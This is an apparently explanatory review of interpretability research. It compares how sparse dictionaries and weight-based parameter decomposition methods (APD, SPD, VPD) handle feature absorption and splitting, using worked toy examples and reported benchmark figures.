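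Bussmann and colleagues compared ordinary and Matryoshka dictionaries on a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but its general latent for female words still fired on both names.

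On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and 40 active per token, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption score of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary batch top-k dictionary. It also split features less, using one latent per first letter on average, while the ordinary dictionary used three. However, it explained 70 per cent of the variance in the activations instead of 72 per cent, and took about 50 per cent longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues ran the language model on the reconstructed activations, its predictions were about as good with either dictionary, at least when more latents were active.

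How much absorption remains depends partly on the number of nested groups and the weight given to the full dictionary's error. Giving that error more weight improved the model's predictions but worsened absorption, and using three groups instead of five had a similar effect. Ten groups reduced absorption slightly further, but made the predictions considerably worse and the latents harder to interpret. If a parent and its child both fall in the last group, only the full dictionary's error involves either of them, so training rewards absorption just as it does without nested groups. In the Gemma dictionary, the last group holds just over half of all the latents. First-letter features are common, so a small dictionary is likely to include them, and tests on them may be weak evidence about rarer parents.

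Jin and colleagues tried to remove the incentive for absorption without ordering the latents. Their method, C²R, takes the square root of the sum of a latent's squared strengths across a whole batch of inputs, adds the same quantity for the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and penalises the total. In a batch of 100 inputs with the frequencies used above, the parent latent in the plain version fires on 25 inputs and the child latent on 5, for a total of √25 + √5 = 7.24. In the absorbed version, the parent latent fires on 20 and the child latent fires on 5 at strength 1.41, for a total of √20 + √10 = 7.63. The ordinary penalty is lower for the absorbed version, at 27.1 against 30, while the C²R penalty is lower for the plain version.

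The method multiplies the total by the squared cosine similarity of the two decoder directions, so that unrelated latents do not merge. That factor is 0 for the plain pair and 0.5 for the absorbed one, which widens the difference between them. The proof that the penalty reduces absorption holds only under a condition on the features' strengths and frequencies. Jin and colleagues found that 88 per cent of the absorbed pairs they examined met this condition. They also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features that have similar directions.

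They compared C²R with Matryoshka autoencoders and with OrtSAE, a 2025 method that penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire. All the dictionaries had about 100 active latents per token. The absorption scores are below, with Gemma's averaged over five training runs.

| Dictionary | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | Qwen3 8B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
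| Batch top-k | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.007 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.041 | 0.002 |

Jin and colleagues present C²R as the best of the methods that preserve reconstruction, but Matryoshka has the lower absorption score on both Gemma and Llama. The difference in reconstruction is small. On Gemma, C²R scored 0.963 and Matryoshka 0.960, where 1 means that the language model's output is unchanged. On Qwen3 8B, even the ordinary dictionary had an absorption score below 0.01, so there was little absorption for any method to remove.

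Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption comes from a flawed training objective rather than a fundamental limit of sparse dictionaries. The results for first-letter features largely support this. Chanin and colleagues were right that adjusting width and sparsity would not be enough, but changing the loss removed most of the measured absorption, with modest drawbacks. Absorption alone is therefore a weak reason to switch from decomposing activations to decomposing weights.

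A stronger reason would be that these remedies, unlike parameter decomposition, don't test what the network uses. A Matryoshka loss favours general latents because they reconstruct many activations, and C²R favours latents that fire consistently. Either could preserve a "starts with S" latent in full even if no later layer used that feature.

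## Why should splitting not pay when the pieces are weights?

Sparse dictionary training never tests what an inactive latent would do if it were switched on. A latent for Wednesdays outputs nothing on Thursdays, so it adds no error there, and the loss can favour a separate latent for each day. In parameter decomposition, training switches unneeded subcomponents back on at arbitrary strengths and penalises any change in the network's output. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as the key reason VPD should not split features.

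### The argument

Suppose VPD divided a general mechanism into narrow subcomponents, one for each kind of input, and marked only one as needed at a time. The masks could then leave the others on. Subcomponents cut from the same mechanism tend to read overlapping directions, and they have no threshold to keep them inactive, so those made for other inputs would also respond to the current input. Their contributions would change the layer's output, and probably the model's prediction. The reconstruction loss would rise, and training should move away from the split.

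Most of these steps follow from how the method works. The last one also depends on the size of two effects, because splitting lowers the penalty on causal importance but adds reconstruction error. Splitting is unfavorable only if the added error outweighs the reduction in the penalty, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not calculate either amount.

The argument also depends on being able to remove the unneeded subcomponents in any combination. Narrow subcomponents could easily pass a weaker test that removed all the unneeded ones at once and checked that the output stayed the same, since each would run only on the inputs it was made for.

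### A lookup table that passes the weaker test

Bushnaq and colleagues construct a deliberately useless decomposition that would pass the weaker test. For every datapoint x, they invent a low-rank component θₓ that gives the original network's output on x when it replaces all the network's weights. The component has a causal importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. Building it requires knowing only the network's outputs, not its internals, so the components amount to a lookup table of the training data.

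This decomposition does well on most of the method's aims. Each input needs just one component, and each component has low rank. The components don't add up to the network's weights, but we can fix that by adding one more, equal to the weights minus the sum of the others, with a causal importance of 0 on every input. Removing every unneeded component on input x leaves only θₓ, which gives exactly the right output.

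The any-combination requirement excludes the lookup table. If θᵧ, the component for another datapoint, stays on, the network processes x with the weights θₓ + θᵧ, and there is no reason to expect that sum to give the right output. θᵧ could also be on at half strength, which would change the weights again.

The requirement has a second purpose. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, a network containing both sets should produce the right output on both. A researcher could then combine explanations of single predictions into an account of, say, how the model closes brackets, which isn't possible with entries in a lookup table.

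The leftover component also reveals a gap in an earlier version of the argument. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues consider a layer that computes a linear map. A transcoder can split such a map into ever finer pieces as it gains latents. They argue that parameter decomposition cannot, because with extra subcomponents the pieces would no longer sum to the original weights. But a leftover that no input needs can always restore the sum, however many spurious pieces there are. The sum constraint therefore prevents splitting only when combined with a test that switches the leftover and the other unneeded pieces back on.

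SPD's random masks provide such a test, so its conclusion may still hold. APD had no such test, because Braun and colleagues tested only the sum of the k most influential components. The lookup table could have passed under APD as long as the influence estimates picked out the right component each time.

The inputs used in training matter as much as the masks. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed a 12-layer language model using only two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The subcomponents reproduced both completions, but removing any of them badly disrupted the model's predictions on general text. Activations on two prompts cover only a small part of the activation space, and training did not determine what the subcomponents should do elsewhere.

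They then trained the decomposition on ordinary text as well, with a catch-all remainder for whatever the two prompts did not use. They found subcomponents specific to the two completions and could remove them with almost no effect on other text, where the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. KL divergence is 0 when two models predict the same probabilities and grows as their predictions differ. The model was the same in both runs, so whether a subcomponent can be removed without affecting other inputs depends on whether training covered similar inputs. The case against splitting therefore applies only to the kinds of input in the training data.

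### The price of splitting a simple mechanism

Bushnaq and colleagues consider a mechanism that properly consists of two subcomponents. If VPD split it into many, each aligned with a different activation vector from the training data, random or adversarial masks would leave some of the wrong subcomponents on. The output would then be too large and point in the wrong direction.

As a made-up example, suppose a layer copies its two-dimensional input unchanged, so its weight matrix is the identity matrix I. It receives three equally common inputs, v₁, v₂ and v₃, all of length 1, at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees.

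Two pieces are enough, one along v₁ and one perpendicular to it. The input v₁ needs only the first piece, while v₂ and v₃ need both, for an average of 5/3 active pieces. The pieces sum to I, and the output is exact under every permitted mask.

The split version has one piece per input: v₁v₁ᵀ, v₂v₂ᵀ and v₃v₃ᵀ. With the other two pieces off, each piece returns its own input exactly, so each input needs only one piece. But the three pieces sum to 1.5 I, which leaves a remainder of −0.5 I. As in VPD, the remainder counts as unneeded on every input.

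Now let the masks vary. On v₁, the second piece reads 0.5 and the third reads −0.5. If r₂, r₃ and r_Δ are the masks on those two pieces and the remainder, the output differs from v₁ by

error = ½(r₂v₂ − r₃v₃ − r_Δv₁).

The three terms cancel when the masks are all equal, because v₂ − v₃ = v₁, but not otherwise. For example, if the second piece is fully on while the third piece and the remainder are off, the output is v₁ + ½v₂, which is 32 per cent too long and points 19 degrees away from v₁.

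Under uniform random masks, the mean squared error is 3 × 1/4 × 1/12 = 1/16, because each of the three terms has a squared length of 1/4 and each mask has a variance of 1/12. The worst masks turn some of the three fully on and the rest fully off, giving an error of 1/4. By symmetry, both figures also apply to v₂ and v₃.

| | Active pieces, on average | Error, others off | Error, random masks | Error, worst mask |
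|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular pieces | 5/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three pieces, one per input | 1 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 |

Let λ be the penalty for each active piece. Under random masks, the total loss is 5λ/3 for the perpendicular pair and λ + 1/16 for the split, so the split has the lower loss if λ is above about 0.094. Under worst-case masks, λ must be above 0.375. VPD gives random and adversarial errors equal weight, which would put the threshold halfway between these values, at about 0.234. The loss can therefore still favour this kind of splitting, but only if λ is large enough. Without the mask test, any positive penalty would favour the three-piece split.

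Two pieces can be arranged better than the perpendicular pair. One piece can write v₁ and give zero on input v₂, while the other writes v₂ and gives zero on input v₁. Only v₃ then needs both pieces, so the average number needed per input falls to 4/3, and the output is still exact under every mask. Compared with this pair, the split saves half as much, and the break-even penalties double to about 0.19 and 0.75.

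Finer splits increase the error. If the same layer has n inputs at evenly spaced angles across 180 degrees, with one piece for each, the mean squared error under random masks is n(n − 2)/48, which is 1/16 for three inputs and 1.67 for ten. Splitting always saves less than one active piece per input, because two pieces are enough for any number of inputs. A transcoder has no such error that grows with the number of inputs. It could give each of the three inputs its own latent, with a threshold high enough to keep it inactive on the other two, and add more latents as more inputs appeared.

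In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues tested a similar case by training rather than by calculation. They inserted an identity matrix between the two steps of the five-feature toy model. A method that split this matrix by feature would find five pieces. SPD had 20 subcomponents but used only two for the identity matrix, and those two summed to it. In a larger version, with 40 features in ten dimensions, it used ten. Both results are what we would expect if the argument is right, at least at the penalties the researchers chose. APD failed to find the right mechanisms in these models.

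It is hard to say how close a language model comes to the break-even point. In VPD's main training run, the combined penalty on causal importance, including the part that depends on how often a subcomponent is needed, ended at about 0.22 per token, or about 0.001 for each of the roughly 205 active subcomponents. Freeing one of them at every token would be worthwhile only if it raised the average of the random and adversarial KL divergences by less than about 0.001.

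The figure may be less strict than it sounds, because it isn't comparable with the 0.234 in the illustration, which refers to squared error in a single layer's output. A split deep inside a language model might barely affect the final prediction, so even a small saving could outweigh that effect.

### Cutting a needed piece in half

Only one of the three pieces above is needed at a time. A piece can also be cut into parts that are always needed together, and the penalty on causal importance handles this case directly. Bushnaq and colleagues note this in a footnote to the SPD paper that explains why their penalty works with a wider range of exponents than a sparse dictionary's does.

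Both kinds of penalty can be a sum of p-th powers. A sparse dictionary applies this penalty to the strengths at which its latents fire, so when p is above 1, splitting a latent lowers the penalty. With p = 2, for example, replacing one latent that fires at strength 1 with two identical latents that fire at 0.5 each would reduce the penalty from 1 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. More copies would reduce it further. Sparse dictionaries therefore keep p at 1 or below.

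In SPD, the penalty applies to causal importance, which does not shrink when a subcomponent gets smaller. If a needed subcomponent is split into two halves, the network needs both, so each half has a causal importance of about 1. The penalty therefore rises from about 1 to about 2 at any value of p. Lowering the two importances to 0.5 would let the masks drop to 0.5, and the mechanism might then run at half strength.

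This protection applies only to parts the network uses at the same time. When each part is used on different inputs, as with v₁, v₂ and v₃, the penalty goes down, and the main remaining disadvantage of splitting is the reconstruction error under masking.

### How harmless are the unneeded subcomponents?

The argument assumes that training makes unneeded subcomponents removable in any combination. As a partial check, Bushnaq and colleagues left out the remainder and measured how well the decomposed language model predicts text under several kinds of mask. They used cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the true next token. The original model's cross-entropy of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 15.

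| Masks | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its causal importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the share of its total training compute that the original model had used by the time it predicted text equally well. The losses look much larger on this measure than in cross-entropy, because a model makes most of its progress early in training. With only the needed subcomponents on, the decomposed model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training.

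The three-piece split was exact with the other pieces off and got worse when random masks brought them back. The language model shows the opposite pattern. Its cross-entropy is 2.94 with all the unneeded subcomponents off and 2.84 with them on at random strengths, so on average they help a little. This is mild evidence against widespread splitting of the kind in the illustration, though the result partly reflects VPD's training loss, which includes random masks but never the case where exactly the needed subcomponents are on. Bushnaq and colleagues say that adding that case to the loss would make the score for that case almost perfect, but that the decomposition might not capture any more of the model's computation.

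They also compared VPD with transcoders when the activations used in training and testing differed. They replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders trained to preserve the model's final output. Each transcoder could receive either clean activations from the original model or activations that earlier transcoders had altered. When training and testing used the same kind of activations, the best transcoders raised cross-entropy by 0.18 on clean activations and 0.32 on altered ones, but the increase was between 1.6 and 3.5 when the kinds differed.

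VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in both settings and when the researchers replaced one layer at a time. VPD was less accurate than the best transcoders in matched conditions but far more stable when conditions changed. A transcoder can learn to compensate for the particular errors of the transcoders before it, while subcomponents have less opportunity to do this because their surroundings change with every new set of masks.

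### Adversarial masks

Random masks are a weak test in a large model, because small effects in opposite directions mostly cancel. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each shift some output by 0.01, half up and half down. Random masks would typically move the output by about 0.03. An adversary could move it by 0.5 by keeping the 50 that push it up and removing the other 50.

Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for damaging masks on a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each, and measured the KL divergence from the original model.

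| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, random masks give a KL divergence of about 0.24. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model is much worse than uniform guessing. After 20 steps its output still makes some sense. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the decomposition as somewhat robust to about 20 steps and not at all robust to 160 or more.

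Vigouroux and Sharkey did somewhat better on a narrower task. They decomposed the same model for CSS, the language for styling web pages, and report an adversarial KL divergence of 0.45 with about 90 active subcomponents per token. CSS is much more uniform than the mixed text the full decomposition has to cover, so this result doesn't show that the full decomposition could be equally robust.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. In theoretical models of superposition, a network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, and the circuits not in use still add a little noise. An unrestricted adversary could align this noise, as in the example with 100 subcomponents, and ruin the output of a decomposition that had found every circuit correctly. To pass the test, the decomposition would have to label almost every circuit important on every input.

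They want the adversary to find systematic faults instead, meaning masks that do damage on many inputs. A researcher who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology, for instance, would remove the relevant subcomponents once and expect the model to behave normally on everything else. A mask tuned to the noise in one sentence wouldn't matter much for that purpose, so their evaluation makes the adversary use the same masks for every text in the batch.

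The reply explains why some weakness under attack is acceptable, but it doesn't fully account for the figures above. The adversary had to use the same masks across 128 texts, which should already limit how far it can exploit noise in any one of them. But with tens of thousands of mask values to adjust, the adversary could still be fitting the noise in that batch. Applying the masks found on one batch to new texts would test this. The masks should do little harm there if they were fitted to noise, and as much harm as before if they exploit a systematic fault.

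Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much greater robustness is achievable but say it is unclear how much robustness the method needs. Their adversary takes only three steps per training batch, although it keeps its progress from one batch to the next. A split that does harm only under masks this adversary rarely finds would add little to the training loss, so VPD could keep it.

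## Under what conditions could a weight decomposition still split a mechanism?

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a toy model with several strengths of causal-importance penalty. When the penalty was too high, one weight matrix split into too many subcomponents.

The model has 100 input features, each a number x between −1 and 1, and learns to return x + ReLU(x) for each. It represents each feature as a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. An MLP layer with only 50 neurons reads from this space through an input matrix and writes back to it through an output matrix. Each feature is present on 1 per cent of inputs, so an input contains one feature on average.

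With a well-chosen penalty, SPD found 100 subcomponents in the input matrix, one for each feature, and 50 in the output matrix. All 50 were necessary whichever feature was present, so Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as a single mechanism of rank 50, which carries the neurons' outputs back to the larger space. When the penalty was too high, SPD split this mechanism into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one per feature.

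Splitting this matrix's mechanism cleanly by feature would reduce the number of subcomponents needed when one feature is present from about 50 to one. In the earlier two-dimensional layer, splitting could never save a full subcomponent per input. The incentive to split is therefore greatest for high-rank mechanisms that the network uses all the time.

In the actual split, each subcomponent's causal importance for its own feature fell well below 1, many subcomponents had some importance for other features, and the reconstruction error was high. A researcher could take these as signs of splitting, and the SPD paper recommends lowering the penalty if causal importances seldom reach 1. The published settings for this model allow 100 subcomponents per matrix, so the splitting may have stopped at about 100 only because no subcomponents were left.

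Bushnaq and colleagues note that any penalty above zero would be enough to favour the right decomposition if unneeded mechanisms had no effect on the output and training had no noise. Under superposition, though, unneeded mechanisms add a little interference, and the penalty has to be large enough to stop them all from counting as needed. In the toy model, too low a penalty left several subcomponents of the input matrix active for the same feature.

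### Negative masks

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues trace the splitting to a detail of SPD's training. The network that predicts causal importance ends with a function that clips its output to between 0 and 1, but SPD gave this function a slope of 0.01 below zero so that training could still revive a subcomponent whose importance had dropped to zero. A raw output of −10 therefore became a causal importance of −0.1, and the subcomponent's masks could range from −0.1 to 1. This had seemed harmless, because a subcomponent with no influence on the output should still have none when its sign is reversed.

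They later found that negative masks made training unstable and that the splitting "largely disappears" without them. VPD doesn't allow negative masks, though it still lets a weak training signal through below zero.

Negative masks may have led to splitting by reducing interference between subcomponents, though the paper doesn't explain the link. Suppose an unneeded subcomponent disturbs the output in proportion to its mask. With random masks between g and 1, the mean squared disturbance is proportional to (1 + g + g²)/3, which is 0.33 when g is 0 and 0.25 when g is −0.5. SPD's penalty treated negative values as 0, so the predictor could make g negative without increasing the penalty and reduce the mean squared disturbance by up to a quarter. Overlapping subcomponents would then interfere less, so splitting would raise the training loss less.

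Bushnaq and colleagues report the effect of the fix in one sentence and give no figure for how much splitting remains. The fix also leaves the basic trade-off in place, because the earlier calculation for a two-dimensional layer involved no negative masks and splitting still had the lower loss once the penalty was high enough. However, in their practical advice for VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues say that too high a penalty makes the decomposition collapse and reconstruct the output poorly. Splitting from a heavy penalty alone may therefore be uncommon in VPD.

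### The frequency penalty

SPD's penalty also has the opposite weakness, since it can leave two unrelated jobs in one subcomponent. Two rank-one matrices add up to another rank-one matrix if they share a read vector or a write vector. For example, if one circuit reads a, another reads b and both write u, then

uaᵀ + ubᵀ = u(a + b)ᵀ.

If the network never needs both circuits at once, the merged subcomponent is needed as often as the two separate ones combined, so the importance penalty is the same. If the network sometimes needs both, merging them lowers the penalty. The penalty therefore never favors separating them.

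Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in practice. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the read vector and the other when it pointed the opposite way.

Bushnaq and colleagues also give a theoretical example from *Ping pong computation in superposition*, which describes a way to pack many circuits into a network when exactly one of them runs on each input. The method divides each layer's width into blocks of memory and computes without error. In the version they discuss, 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers only 21 neurons wide. The circuits form eight groups of eight, and those in a group share the neurons they read from or write to. The matrices in each group add up to a single rank-one matrix, so a decomposition could use eight subcomponents instead of 64. Each input needs one subcomponent either way, so the importance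 penalty is the same for both.

VPD adds a frequency penalty to break this tie. Let s be the number of token positions in a training batch where the network needs a given subcomponent. (Strictly, s is the sum of the causal importances, each raised to the power p.) The importance penalty is proportional to s, and the frequency penalty to s log₂(1 + s). VPD adds the two, with half as much weight on the frequency penalty. The penalties for 1,000 uses, divided evenly among different numbers of subcomponents, are as follows.

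| Subcomponents | Uses of each | Importance penalty | Frequency penalty | Combined, as in VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,967 | 5,984 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 8,969 | 5,484 |
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 7,972 | 4,986 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

At first, each halving lowers the frequency penalty by about one unit per use. In the ping-pong example, if each of the 64 circuits runs 100 times, the frequency penalty is 61,732 for eight merged subcomponents and 42,613 for 64 separate ones. The penalty therefore favors separating the circuits, as VPD's developers intended.

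The last row of the table is a lookup table, with a separate subcomponent for each use, and it has the lowest penalty. The penalty alone would keep dividing subcomponents while there was spare capacity, so only the mask test can prevent needless splits. The pressure to divide is weaker for rare mechanisms, because s is a count within one batch of 32,768 token positions. A subcomponent that the network needs only once in a batch incurs the same penalty whether or not it is divided.

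Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by the precision needed to store each subcomponent. Rounding a subcomponent's numbers does a little damage each time the network uses it. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, a subcomponent used four times as often must have half the rounding error to keep the total damage the same, which takes one more bit per number. So the required precision grows with the logarithm of s. They say they chose the formula largely through trial and error and are not confident it is the best one.

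### An exact split

The mask test penalises a split only if the unneeded pieces affect the output. Some splits have no such effect. As a made-up example, let m, a and g be perpendicular directions of length 1 in a layer's input, where m marks an open bracket, a marks arithmetic and g marks German prose. A piece umᵀ responds to an open bracket by writing u, which makes a closing bracket more likely. If brackets occur only in arithmetic and German, the piece has two kinds of input, m + a and m + g, and it writes u on both. It can be rewritten as

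umᵀ = ½u(m + a − g)ᵀ + ½u(m − a + g)ᵀ.

| Input | Original piece | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| m + a | u | u | 0 |
| m + g | u | 0 | u |

The halves add up to the original piece. Each input needs only one of them, and the other outputs exactly 0, so no choice of masks can cause an error and the split passes the any-combination test.

If each kind of input occurs 500 times in a batch, the importance penalty is 1,000 with or without the split, so SPD's penalty favours neither. VPD's combined penalty falls from 5,984 to 5,484 with the split, so it favours splitting. But the network does the same thing with brackets in both contexts, and a person would probably call it one mechanism. The claim that VPD cannot split features in principle is therefore too strong, at least for cases as tidy as this one.

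Real text usually has open brackets in other contexts too. For these brackets, the input is m and each half writes ½u, so the network needs both halves. Once they make up more than about 8 per cent of all the brackets, the undivided piece has the lower penalty.

The split causes a bigger problem in arithmetic without an open bracket, where the input is just a. The original piece outputs 0, but the halves output ½u and −½u, which cancel only if their masks are equal. VPD would have to count both halves as needed throughout arithmetic text or accept an error. Most tokens in arithmetic are not open brackets, so the disadvantages of this split would outweigh its benefits. Exact splits are more plausible when the distinguishing directions occur only together with the general one. For instance, a mechanism for female names might split into a piece for "Lily" and a piece for "Sue", because the direction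 specific to "Lily" rarely appears without a female name.

Training might also fail to find a split that would lower the loss. If the second half grows gradually while the first gradually stops handling German brackets, the network needs both on those inputs partway through, so the combined penalty rises from 5,984 to about 8,726 before falling to 5,484. Absorption in a sparse autoencoder has no such barrier, since every step towards it lowers the loss. But VPD starts from random subcomponents, so it could arrive at the split without first learning the undivided piece.

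### How many exact pieces can there be?

Weight decompositions face a limit on exact splitting that sparse dictionaries do not. Each subcomponent is linear, so if it outputs 0 on two inputs, it must also output 0 on their sum. In the earlier example with inputs at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the input at 60 degrees was the sum of the other two. Any subcomponent that output 0 at 0 and 120 degrees therefore had to output 0 at 60 degrees as well, which made an exact three-way split impossible.

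In general, an exact split can only separate cases that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. One piece can therefore divide into at most as many exact parts as its matrix has input dimensions. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the limit is 768 for most matrices and 3,072 for those that read from the MLP neurons. A latent's threshold removes the need for linear independence, so a sparse dictionary can use any number of latents for one feature.

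The actual number should usually be much lower, because each part must also output 0 wherever the original piece does. The model represents 50,277 tokens in only 768 dimensions, so its inputs are far from independent. Curved features also make splitting harder. If the days of the week lay exactly on a circle, a subcomponent could output 0 on at most two of them unless it output 0 on all seven. Any exact split would include a piece that covered three days or fewer and output 0 on the rest. An exact split by day would therefore be impossible, though a sparse dictionary could make one.

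The same limit helps explain the SPD result. The input matrix takes input from 1,000 dimensions, where 100 random directions are almost certainly linearly independent, so it can be split exactly into one piece per feature. The output matrix takes input from only 50 neurons, so splitting it into one piece for each of the 100 features always causes some error, and only a heavy penalty could make that error worthwhile.

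However, the limit applies to the output of a single matrix, while VPD tests the output of the whole network, and later layers may discard small errors. In the toy model with five features in two dimensions, the second step multiplies by Wᵀ, which has only two input dimensions but can be split into five pieces, one per output. When only the first feature is present, the bias and the ReLU set the other four outputs to 0, and those outputs stay at 0 even if their pieces are partly or wholly removed. Later layers in a language model could also discard the errors from a split with more pieces than the limit allows.

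### Which divisions are wanted?

VPD's loss doesn't distinguish the ping-pong circuits from the bracket example. In both, one rank-one matrix divides into several that share a read or write vector, and the network needs each of them on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues want to separate the ping-pong circuits because they are unrelated, but the frequency penalty doesn't measure whether two circuits are related.

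One possible criterion is how later layers use the result. The two bracket pieces both write u, so the next layer can't distinguish them from that output alone, which is a good reason to count them as one mechanism. But circuits in a ping-pong group can also share the neurons they write to, and the network may distinguish them using other information, so a shared output is evidence of a single mechanism but doesn't prove it.

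Another option is to choose the division that gives the shortest description of the network. The frequency penalty is already justified by description length, but that argument takes the set of subcomponents as fixed and includes no penalty for adding another. A one-time penalty for each subcomponent would discourage some needless divisions. With enough text, however, the reduction in the frequency penalty from splitting a mechanism would outweigh any one-time penalty, because the reduction recurs every time the network uses the mechanism.

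Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they lack "a principled, general-purpose measure of the computational simplicity" of a subcomponent. They describe the rank limit and the frequency penalty as proxies, and note that a short description of the weights active on an input may differ from a short description of the computation those weights perform.

Even in a toy model, the right division can be unclear. Braun and colleagues used APD to divide the output matrix of the model with 100 features into about 100 components. Bushnaq and colleagues were at first unsure whether the matrix should contain one mechanism per feature or a single large one, and decided on a single one after seeing SPD's result. They think APD split the matrix because k was badly chosen, and note that SPD's components reproduce the network's computation more cleanly.

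The dimensional limit supports the view that the 100-way division was wrong for this network, but it also suggests that the answer depends on the number of neurons. If the layer had 200 neurons and the features produced independent activations in them, an exact split by feature would exist, and SPD would favour it at any penalty above zero, even though the output matrix would still do the same job of carrying the neurons' outputs back. One could reply that a network with more neurons than features can keep a separate circuit for each feature, so SPD would be right to report 100 mechanisms. Whether that is correct depends on the definition of a mechanism and can't be determined from the loss alone.

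The method may also fail to separate mechanisms that the network always uses together. Two attention subcomponents in VPD's main decomposition, which help the model attend to recent tokens, are needed on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens. In the online discussion of the VPD post by Bushnaq and colleagues, a commenter concedes that the method would probably struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if the network used all of them at every position. The commenter adds that the problem is more manageable when the network uses the circuits only some of the time, unless it always uses them together. The penalties depend only on when the network needs each subcomponent, so they cannot favour one way of dividing such circuits over another. The same ambiguity appears in the toy model, where the output matrix's 50 subcomponents add up to the right matrix but have arbitrary individual directions.

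For a new model, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest starting with a frequency penalty about half as strong as the importance penalty. They warn that if the frequency penalty is too weak, VPD tends to find fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated jobs. The number of subcomponents therefore depends partly on this setting, even with the same network and capacity.

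## Does the number of components in use stop growing when more are allowed?

Penalty settings affect how many subcomponents a decomposition uses, but splitting in sparse dictionaries depends mainly on dictionary width. The equivalent test for parameter decomposition is to allow more subcomponents while keeping the other settings fixed. If the network determines the number of its mechanisms, the extra subcomponents should stay unused. This is easiest to check in toy models, where a researcher can usually work out the right number beforehand and then allow more.

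### Toy models with a known answer

The table covers toy models that APD and SPD decomposed with a known capacity. Where a row has two numbers, the first is for the matrices that read the input features, and the second is for the identity matrix or the MLP output matrices.

| Toy model | Method | Known mechanisms or rank | Capacity | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 40 | 50 | 40 |
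| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| The same, with a hidden identity matrix | SPD | 5 and 2 | 20 per matrix | 5 and 2 |
| 100 functions, one MLP layer | APD | 100 | 130 | 100, with some overlap |
| 100 functions, one MLP layer | SPD | 100 and 50 | 100 per matrix | 100 and 50 |
| 100 functions, two MLP layers | APD | 100 | 200 | About one per function, with more overlap |
| 100 functions, two MLP layers | SPD | 100 and 50 | 400 per matrix | 100 and 50 |
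| 102 functions, three MLP layers | SPD | 102 and 51 | 500 per matrix | 102 and 51 |

The first three rows are versions of the superposition model, in which each column of the weight matrix should be one mechanism. Braun and colleagues compared each true column with the closest piece APD found, and the average cosine similarity was at least 0.996. Bushnaq and colleagues report 1.000 for SPD. In the five-feature model, SPD's 15 surplus subcomponents shrank to almost nothing. APD also handled the five-feature model, but only after a change to how it estimated each component's influence. It failed on the versions with a hidden identity matrix.

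The 100-function model from the previous section computes x + ReLU(x) for 100 features with only 50 neurons, which Braun and colleagues call compressed computation. The models in the last three rows have their neurons spread over two or three layers, and each function uses neurons in every layer. For these models, SPD's counts of 100 or 102 are of whole components, each made up of subcomponents from several matrices.

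The two- and three-layer models are a better test than the one-layer model because SPD had four or five times as many subcomponents as it needed in each input matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the results for these two models varied with the random seed (the starting values for training), which they suspect is due to unlucky starting points. In the one-layer model, SPD had exactly 100 subcomponents for an input matrix with 100 mechanisms, so it had no room to split them. It did have room in the output matrix, where it used 50 of 100, but Bushnaq and colleagues settled on 50 as the right answer only after seeing this result.

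APD's mistakes on the 100-function model include splitting that has little to do with capacity. Its batch top-k rule fixes how many components are active in each batch. An input contains one feature on average, so a batch of 256 inputs contains about 256 features. Braun and colleagues set k to 1.28 per input, or about 328 per batch, so that features would almost never outnumber active components. Most batches therefore had more active components than they needed, and APD spread some functions over several components. When the researchers allowed only one component per input, the error was large for a noticeable minority of functions.

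Training with k at 1 reduced this problem, but it left many batches with more features than active components, and more components ended up handling two functions. Limiting each component to rank one in each layer almost solved both problems in the two-layer model.

Braun and colleagues also tested whether removing APD's unneeded components changed the output. On each input, they removed half of the components but kept those for the features that were present. The output usually changed little, but on some inputs the error was much larger because a removed component held part of a second function that the input needed.

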